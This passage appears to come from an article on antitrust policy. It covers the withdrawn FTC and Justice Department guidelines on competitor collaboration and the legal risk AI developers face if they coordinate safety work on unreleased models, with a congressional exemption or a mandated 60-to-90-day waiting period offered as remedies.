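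The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and the replacement is pending. Companies can still look to past court decisions, but those rarely involve anything like an unreleased AI model.

New guidance would also leave companies open to lawsuits from customers and state governments. A statement or letter describes only what the agencies intend to do, though judges may find it persuasive. Even if the Justice Department approved a joint safety project, its members could still face a case like *Buist*. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. It could also require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed in November, and then the companies would not need an agreement.
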